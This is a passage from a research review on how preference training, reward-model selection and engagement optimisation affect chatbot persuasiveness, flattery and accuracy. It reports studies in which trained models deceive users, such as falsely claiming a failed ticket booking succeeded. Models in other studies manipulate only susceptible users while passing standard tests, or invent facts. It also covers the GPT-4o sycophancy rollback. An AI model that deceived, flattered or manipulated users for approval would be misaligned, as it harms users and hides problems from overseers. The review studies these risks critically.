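A confident tone may also help explain AI's advantage, since raters tend to trust assertive text. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and that these words were associated with greater compliance. But DeepSeek used them more often than Claude and persuaded less. In the trial with debaters, the AI used fewer of them than people did and was still more persuasive. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on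 facts in 71% of their conversations. AI led by 6 points in those conversations too, so neglect of stories and feelings does not explain why the human persuaders lost.

These results apply more to live chat than to writing. A columnist has hours to gather facts, so an advantage that depends on speed could disappear in a written article. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, since models roughly matched people at writing single messages, but most of those models are old. The Reddit comments suggest the advantage can persist in writing, because people on a forum can also take their time, though few of them write 16 drafts as the model did. A trial could test whether speed explains the advantage by giving expert writers a day to produce one article and comparing it with one article by a current model.

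### Finished assistants on one side only

Like the blind tests of prose, these trials used only finished assistants, so none of them isolates the effect of preference training. The models' advantage may also come from the instructions to persuade.

Preference training might make AI more persuasive by making its messages longer, which leaves room for more claims. But the instructions to supply information could have had the same effect on a model with only supervised fine-tuning. The coached debaters tied with the slowed AI, which makes a large gain from style alone unlikely, unless preference training also improved the AI's short messages and it would have lost without that training.

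## Persuasion experiments that vary the training

Three studies give a better idea of what training contributes to persuasion because they kept the task the same and varied either the training or how a system chose among its replies. All three used opinion change as the signal, whereas ordinary preference training uses raters' choices of the better answer.

### A study of 19 models

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of the three studies. It first appeared as a preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, also led the later trial with debaters and canvassers. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom took part in its three experiments. Many took part more than once, so the experiments' sample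 sizes add up to 76,977.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The study covered 707 statements from the left and the right. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The effects below are percentage-point differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. No human persuaders took part, so the study compares models only with one another.

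### Selecting replies by predicted belief change

The researchers used conversations from the first experiment to make models more persuasive in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. The other was best-of-N selection. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

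They tried both methods on the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and only selection on commercial models. The paper calls the untreated versions "Base", but all of them had training beyond pretraining. The Llama models had supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary conversations, and the commercial models had their developers' full post-training.

| Method | Models | Effect without it, in points | Added by the method |
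|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by reward model | Llama | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama | 7.3 | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Selection by reward model | Commercial | 9.8 | +0.63 |

Selection therefore made the Llama models about a third more persuasive, while imitating successful conversations had almost no effect. The abstract's figure for post-training, a boost of "as much as 51%", is the largest gain, not the typical one. Selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But this system was larger than the Llama model alone, because it also used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to judge a dozen drafts at every turn.

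The gain for commercial models was also inconsistent. Selecting replies with a reward model changed their effect by −0.08 points in one experiment and +0.80 in the next, where it chose among 20 replies. The researchers suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's replies more alike, so the reward model gains less by choosing among them. Halving the variation in replies would halve the gain, even for a perfect judge. The explanation fits other experiments, which found that replies vary less after preference training.

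All the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could also choose between strategies would probably have gained more.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

Larger models were more persuasive when their post-training was the same. Among open models the researchers fine-tuned identically, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion. Among models that companies post-trained in their own ways, the increase was only 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), so size did not clearly predict persuasiveness.

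The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version moved them by 8.6. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. When the researchers compared the two GPT-4o versions across all the conditions of that experiment, the newer one moved attitudes 3.5 points more. That is slightly more than the 3.2-point gain that their fitted line for all models predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing.

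The gap between the versions is therefore large, but it is less certain that the gap exceeds the gain from a hundredfold increase. Given the uncertainty in the fitted line, that gain could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.3 points, and this range assumes that the line holds so far beyond the models tested. The researchers attribute the gap to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the changes may or may not have involved human preferences.

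### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, assigned at random. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties the case to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, both did worse than the plain instruction. Asking for facts added about as much persuasion as the reward model did for Llama, and it required no further training.

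The researchers also tested personalisation by putting facts about the participant in the prompt, the fine-tuning data or the information given to the reward model. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

To find out why the factual strategy worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

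Yet extra claims explain little of the reward model's effect. For the Llama models, selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Most of the gain must have come from some other quality of the selected replies, such as better-chosen facts or a closer response to what the person had just written. The researchers also randomly assigned strategies rather than numbers of claims, so the factual strategy may have worked partly by changing how the model organised its case.

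A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, though all the messages came from one model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that changes that made models more persuasive generally lowered the share of accurate claims.

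| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by reward model, Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use invented facts, Llama 405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The instruction to supply facts also lowered accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

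The team also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given their combination of model, training, strategy and personalisation. These moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI averaged 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

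The inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary factual instruction but persuaded no better. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to make more factual claims starts including false ones. Either way, a developer's reward for belief change does not discourage the errors.

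### A test with written texts

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, directly compared supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation and got nearly the opposite result. They further trained a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Anthropic's published dataset of arguments for various claims, which includes readers' ratings of each claim before and after reading an argument for it.

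In the supervised stage, the model learned to imitate the arguments. For the preference stage, the researchers paired arguments for the same claim if their measured effects differed by more than 2 points on the rating scale. They then used a variant of DPO to make the model more likely to produce the more effective argument in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

The test had 835 participants in the United States. Each read texts from a single source on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation and whether to expand the Supreme Court. They rated their position on the issue before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to the reader's age, politics, values and other details, while the neutral texts were the same for everyone.

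| Source of the texts | Readers | Average change in position |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama before persuasive training | 164 | 0.103 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| After preference optimisation as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Supervised fine-tuning increased the effect by a statistically significant 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added another 0.03, which was not significant. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, although it had a persuasive prompt and the reader's profile. This is puzzling because a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved British readers by 6.1 points in the larger study.

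A supplementary analysis makes the results harder to interpret. When the effect of each text was allowed to depend on the reader's starting position, GPT-4's text had a larger effect than the neutral text, and the preference-optimised model's text had a smaller effect than the supervised model's, at all three starting positions examined. The plain averages barely differ in either comparison. Random assignment should have given the groups similar starting positions, so the two analyses should agree more closely. The researchers did not preregister the study, which they attribute to an oversight.

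### Why the two results differ

The smaller study had too few readers to rule out a useful gain from preference optimisation. The 95% interval for the added effect, calculated from the study's figures, is roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. In the larger study, selection made the Llama models about 32% more persuasive. The same percentage gain in the smaller study, measured from the neutral text, would be about 0.16 standard deviations, which is well inside that interval. Detecting a gain of that size reliably would take around 650 readers for each version of the model. Dalmiere and colleagues say their result does not establish that preference optimisation has no benefit.

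The smaller study's preference data were also weaker. Its pairs came from the same arguments the model had already imitated, so the model had less left to learn from them, whereas the larger study's reward model learned from 56,283 conversations. Some pairs may also have reflected differences between readers rather than arguments, if an easily persuaded person read one argument and a stubborn person read the other. The preference stage made only 3 passes through the data, compared with 10 in the supervised stage, and its learning rate was no more than a tenth as high. Low learning rates are usual for preference training, but with little data this training may hardly have changed the model.

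A reward model has more opportunities to influence a conversation than a single written text. In a seven-turn chat, the system can choose the best of 12 replies seven times, each time responding to what the person has just said. A written text can't be adjusted in response to the reader's objections. The larger study found conversation more persuasive than a written message to begin with, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

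Selection also requires less of an 8-billion-parameter model than preference optimisation does, because the model has to write only one good reply in 12 attempts, which a much larger model then picks out. After preference optimisation, the small model has to write a good reply by itself every time.

The studies also disagree about supervised fine-tuning, probably mainly because they started with different models. The Llama models in the larger study could already hold a persuasive conversation, and training them to imitate examples added little. The smaller study's starting model moved readers only slightly more than the neutral text did, so examples of good arguments could improve it much more. Confirming this explanation would require a single experiment that varies both the starting model and the training method.

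### A model persuading another model

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to change the persuading model's parameters, which neither of the other studies did. But the listener it had to persuade was another language model. Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts to judge whether the listener's changes of opinion were reasonable, but no one tried to persuade the reviewers themselves.

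The experiment draws on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory about influencing someone by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy works and will support it if that chance reaches 50%. A persuader who discloses everything wins support 30% of the time. If the persuader instead presents favourable evidence every time the policy works and in three out of seven cases when it does not, the listener sees favourable evidence 60% of the time. The policy works in half of those cases, which is just enough for support. The persuader has doubled the rate of support without deceiving the listener about how the evidence was chosen.

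During training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model argued for a claim, and a fixed 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the listener, then chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The smaller model received a higher reward the closer the listener moved to support. Cheng and You tested the trained model on listeners that were not used in training. The table shows the average movement on the seven-point scale before and after training with PPO, one of the two reinforcement-learning algorithms Cheng and You tried.

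| Listener | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, used in training | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

Training made the model more persuasive to all three listeners, so it had not just learned the quirks of one. As in the study with British participants, a longer exchange was more persuasive than a single message. But DeepSeek-R1, which did not have this training, moved the Llama listener by 1.27 points over three rounds, more than three times as far as the trained model did.

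The choice of listener made a much larger difference than the training. Before any training, a single message moved Mistral by 1.21 points and did not move Llama. Human listeners could differ from both, and the experiment does not show which they resemble more. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o was poor at predicting which chatbot a particular person would prefer, which is another reason for caution. Cheng and You therefore show that reinforcement learning can optimise a measure of persuasion, but they provide only indirect evidence that it would persuade people.

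### Changing minds and pleasing raters

Rewarding a model for changing beliefs can conflict with rewarding it for being liked. Raters tend to have at least a modest preference for answers that agree with the user, but a model trying to persuade someone who opposes its case has to disagree with them. A model that had learned to please might concede the point and earn a good rating without changing the person's opinion. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the agreeable chatbot did change attitudes, but by making people more certain that they had been right.

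Raters' other preferences, such as for longer answers and a confident tone, could make a model more persuasive by accident. None of the three studies trained a model on people's preferences and then measured whether it changed their minds, so it is unclear which of these tendencies would be stronger in an ordinary assistant.

The study of 19 models allows a rough comparison between full post-training and supervised fine-tuning alone. Before persuasion training, its smaller Llama model moved attitudes by about 6 points and the two Llama models averaged 7.3, which implies about 8.6 for the larger one. Hackenburg and colleagues had given that model only supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had been through OpenAI's full post-training, also moved attitudes by 8.6 points. Outside estimates suggest the two models used about the same amount of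 computing in pretraining. On these figures, OpenAI's post-training, including its preference training, made GPT-4o no more persuasive than supervised fine-tuning made Llama.

This estimate compares different models in separate experiments and assumes that the two Llama models counted equally in the average. The conversations used to fine-tune Llama may also have come from a chatbot with preference training and passed on some of its tendencies. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, so later post-training made a difference, but only OpenAI knows which part was responsible.

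## Training on engagement, and what deployed chatbots show

A developer who wants people to keep using a chatbot can track whether users reply, ask for a different answer or come back the next day, and reward the model accordingly, without asking anyone which answer is better. This trains the model for engagement rather than raters' approval. A user who keeps typing may be enjoying the conversation or still struggling to get a usable answer, and the log looks much the same in both cases.

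Training chatbots on users' ratings may do little to change how users behave. In PRISM-X, participants rated the tuned chatbots as more engaging but hardly typed more to them. Training on users' behaviour has had much larger effects, at least in one company's tests.

### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

Researchers were training chatbots on user engagement before ChatGPT existed. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 small dialogue models online and collected about 45,000 exchanges with users. They thought it unnatural to make people rate every reply, so they rewarded signs of enjoyment in what users typed, such as laughter and positive sentiment. Eighty crowdworkers then chatted with the trained bots and rated them higher than bots trained with an existing method. The project also produced an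 early example of over-optimisation. When a bot was rewarded for asking questions, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, it asked only questions and made them as long as it could.

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, then tested the idea by measuring whether users returned, something companies often try to improve. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature. They had found that training on ordinary conversations made it bland.

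They then trained small reward models on logs of users' conversations. One predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and a third whether both would happen. Chai used these models for best-of-N selection among four candidate replies, not for reinforcement learning.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and others the old one. Chai assigned new users to the plain chatbot or to one of the three reward models, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the plain chatbot. Retention is the share of users who came back on the thirtieth day.

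| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The 30.3% figure, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, is a relative increase. If 10% of the plain chatbot's users had come back on day 30, about 13% of the other group would have. Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying rates, because the app's growth and design changes also affected them.

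The reward that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. A reply can draw another message because it is intriguing, because it is confusing, or because it ends with a question. Users who rarely had to ask for a new reply had a better reason to return, even though their conversations were barely longer. Engagement therefore includes at least two outcomes, conversation length and return visits, that training can increase separately. Researchers who count only messages could pick the wrong version of a chatbot.

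Users' explicit ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour. Chai asked users to rate a small share of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance. One trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than seeking excellent ones.

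More data lengthened conversations more than a larger reward model did. Ten times as many logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added 5. Conversation length also depended on response speed, which is unrelated to the writing. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%.

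Chai's experiment is unusually direct evidence that selecting for engagement increases it. Chai assigned users at random, measured what they did over a month, and included a control that PRISM-X lacked, a model with supervised fine-tuning alone. But the experiment used GPT-J, which dates from 2021, and a weak chatbot leaves a reward model more bad replies to reject. Chai also had a commercial interest in the result, and the preprint contains placeholders where numbers should be. The control was another chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether people would rather talk to a person. Irvine and colleagues did not report whether users who came back more often were better off for it.

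### Simulated buyers, voters and followers

Companies may also train models to compete for customers, votes or attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, GPT-4o mini played 20 invented people, who each read two versions, commented on them and chose one.

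El and Zou trained the models to imitate the versions most of the audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked about 1,000 new messages per task for misrepresentation, disinformation and other problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference.

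| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | Problem | Share of messages before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
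| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the trained models plainly invented some claims. A pitch for a watch case described it as soft silicone, although the product description gave no material. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the article said at least 78.

The best-known figure from this work is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. In sales, each model made about four more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. If the samples are treated as separate, only the two social media changes in the table, Qwen's rise and Llama's fall, are clearly larger than chance would produce. Overall, though, problems increased in nine of the ten combinations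 of model and problem that El and Zou examined.

Their abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training runs. This makes the trade-off look neater than it was. When Llama was trained by imitation alone, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%. When it was trained with text feedback, sales rose by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

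When El and Zou described the audience members by age, income and other demographic facts instead of with short biographies, the models still learned to win. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer. The harms that come from training for approval therefore depend on what the audience likes and what it fails to notice.

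In one test, real people compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), they said the trained version would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the simulated audience's 55.9% and suggests that the gain in appeal was real. However, the test did not measure actual purchases, include descriptions written by humans, or cover elections or social media. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may penalize invented claims, which their simulated audience had little means of doing.

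### Users who reward manipulation

A model that learns from raters usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average, whereas one that learns from its users can adapt to each of them. To test how this adaptation might affect a model's behavior, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

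In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the user wanted to travel. In other scenarios, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs again.

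Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in these tests to reward bad behaviour. They accept that this is unrealistic for most people, especially in conversations that resemble therapy, where many would value an unwelcome truth. So they repeated the therapy scenario with only a small share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with some background on the user, which gave the model a clue about whether they were susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

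A developer would have trouble seeing this in averages. If the model mistreats one user in 50, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about two bad ones, and overall satisfaction will still look good. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy scenario, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give false reassurance. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced harm in several scenarios. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

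The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward manipulation and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users reward it or how strongly. Products that remember past conversations do give a model many clues about the user. Other researchers found that a one-paragraph user profile made most models more agreeable without further training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

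The best-documented case from a real product is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, began withdrawing it four days later, and explained what had happened in two statements.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, described the withdrawn model as "overly flattering or agreeable". The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

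In a longer statement on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.5 points on the primary signal and gains 1.5 points on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.30 points, and training makes it rarer. If they make up 30%, flattery raises the total by 0.10 points, and training makes it more common. A developer who adds a useful signal can therefore unknowingly switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it, even if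 users' tastes and the primary signal stay the same.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its change of tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the users' response, and it released the update.

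After two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model's behaviour did not meet its expectations. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI said could raise safety concerns. The company also said that people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice had not been a primary focus at the time. On the Sunday after the release, staff changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and the next day they began restoring an earlier version of the model. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over such problems even if A/B tests looked good.

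The episode resembles the experiments in which people rated supportive advice more highly even though it made them more certain they had been right in a quarrel. But in this case, a company relied on a similar preference when deciding what to release to a product with 500 million weekly users. It is less clear that the thumbs ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It could have tested that explanation by training the same update without the ratings, but it published no such comparison.

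### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI's statements mention "usage patterns" only in passing. *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which gives these patterns a larger role. They report that by April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. The company narrowed many candidate updates to a handful and tested them on users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

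Choosing releases this way can increase engagement over successive updates, even if training doesn't reward it. If five candidates differ at random in how often people come back, the best of the five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and developers make another such choice with each update.

HH's A/B test may have been right despite the model's poor reception. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have disliked a style that most people enjoyed or barely noticed. Some users may also have tired of the flattery only after seeing it repeatedly. The published accounts do not show which explanation is right.

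Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o that persuaded British participants more than its predecessor did may have been GG or a close relative. If so, training on users' choices is one possible explanation for the difference. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding, and any of these changes could have contributed.

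Later reporting suggests that users' choices had shaped GPT-4o for some time. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli quoting a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and the company trained the model on their choices. Versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. According to what appears to be the same article, reposted by Low (2025), the method greatly increased the number of daily ChatGPT users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump".

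If this account is accurate, it describes the closest thing to a large-scale test of whether preference training makes a chatbot more engaging. The training used choices between two answers, as ordinary preference training does, except that users made the choices, and use rose without much gain in capability. But the evidence is unnamed people's descriptions of internal figures. Neither account gives the size of the increase or the baseline, and ChatGPT was growing and adding features throughout the period.

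### Heavy use and harm

Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of how much good it does. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that these are correlations. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more, so heavy use may not be the cause.

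Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A count of known cases cannot give a rate or show how many people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed its users and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Both groups are far smaller than the 2% of susceptible users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, so they would be even harder to detect in an average across all users.

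### What has changed since

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and challenged delusions more. Outside researchers who tested it found it safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose among personalities such as "friendly" and "candid".

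Two months later, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports, citing the *Journal*'s article, Altman asked in another memo for "better use of user signals". According to the version that Low reposted, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback. OpenAI had evidently not concluded from the GPT-4o episode that it should stop using such feedback, and it may have had good reason. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and Chai's results suggest that avoiding poor replies does much to bring people back.

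OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. The company said 0.1% of users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, and some of them protested that the newer GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength. GPT-4o was no longer the default by then, so these users had deliberately chosen it. Their loyalty shows that a chatbot's manner can appeal strongly to some people, but it doesn't show what the other 99.9% would have preferred.

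A more recent change may reduce engagement, at least as measured by the number of messages. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions in reply to casual requests for advice and uses less formatting. A company that wanted only longer conversations would have kept the questions. The model also draws more on what ChatGPT knows about the user, which could make its answers more useful but gives it more material for flattery.

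### What developers say about engagement

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She said it also pays attention to whether users return, because that shows the product is useful. Anthropic says in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that Claude should not actively optimise for engagement or for users' reliance on it.

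Both companies are describing their own intentions. In its description, OpenAI does not deny trying to increase use, and users may return because ChatGPT helped them or because it flattered them. Anthropic's description sets a standard for how the model should behave but does not cover which figures the company uses to choose between versions. A developer could truthfully say that it never rewards a model for time spent and still release the version people use most.

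Outsiders could check such statements if developers disclosed which user signals enter the reward, how much weight each one has and which figures they use to decide on a release. An auditor could then ask for two versions of the same update, one trained with user feedback and one without, and test both for sycophancy, accuracy and return visits. The auditor would need to examine results for people in distress separately, since averages can hide effects on them.

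A longer test would address OpenAI's point about short-term feedback. The company could keep a random group of users on the older version for six months, then ask them and users of the new version, well after their conversations, whether the advice had turned out to be good. If users of the new version returned more often but were no more satisfied with the advice, the company would have increased engagement without making the product more useful.

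### Clicks and comments

None of this evidence compares AI writing with human writing, because every control was another chatbot. The simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* only stated which post they preferred, and Chai measured conversations, so neither shows whether people click more on a headline written by a model than on one written by a person. Publishers and advertisers could easily test this, since they already count clicks and comments and can show different readers different texts.

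The closest field evidence is mixed. In the covert Reddit experiment, AI comments earned awards for changing a poster's mind far more often than human comments, but self-published books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Both comparisons reflect factors besides writing quality, and neither measures clicks.

Comparing AI and human posts as they appear on a platform would have similar problems. Accounts that post AI text may post more often, have fewer followers or choose different topics. The platform's ranking system also determines who sees each post, so a headline that gets a few early clicks may reach more people, which magnifies a small initial difference. Many posts also combine a person's draft with a model's edits, so they are neither purely AI nor purely human.

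A publisher could avoid most of these problems by commissioning two headlines for each article, one from an experienced editor and one from a model, and randomly showing each reader one of them in the same position. If 1.0% of readers click on one headline and 1.1% on the other, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 163,000 readers per headline. That result would cover only one article, so the test would need many articles and several editors. It should also record whether readers stayed to read and whether the headline was accurate, since a model could get more clicks by writing headlines that promise more than the articles deliver.
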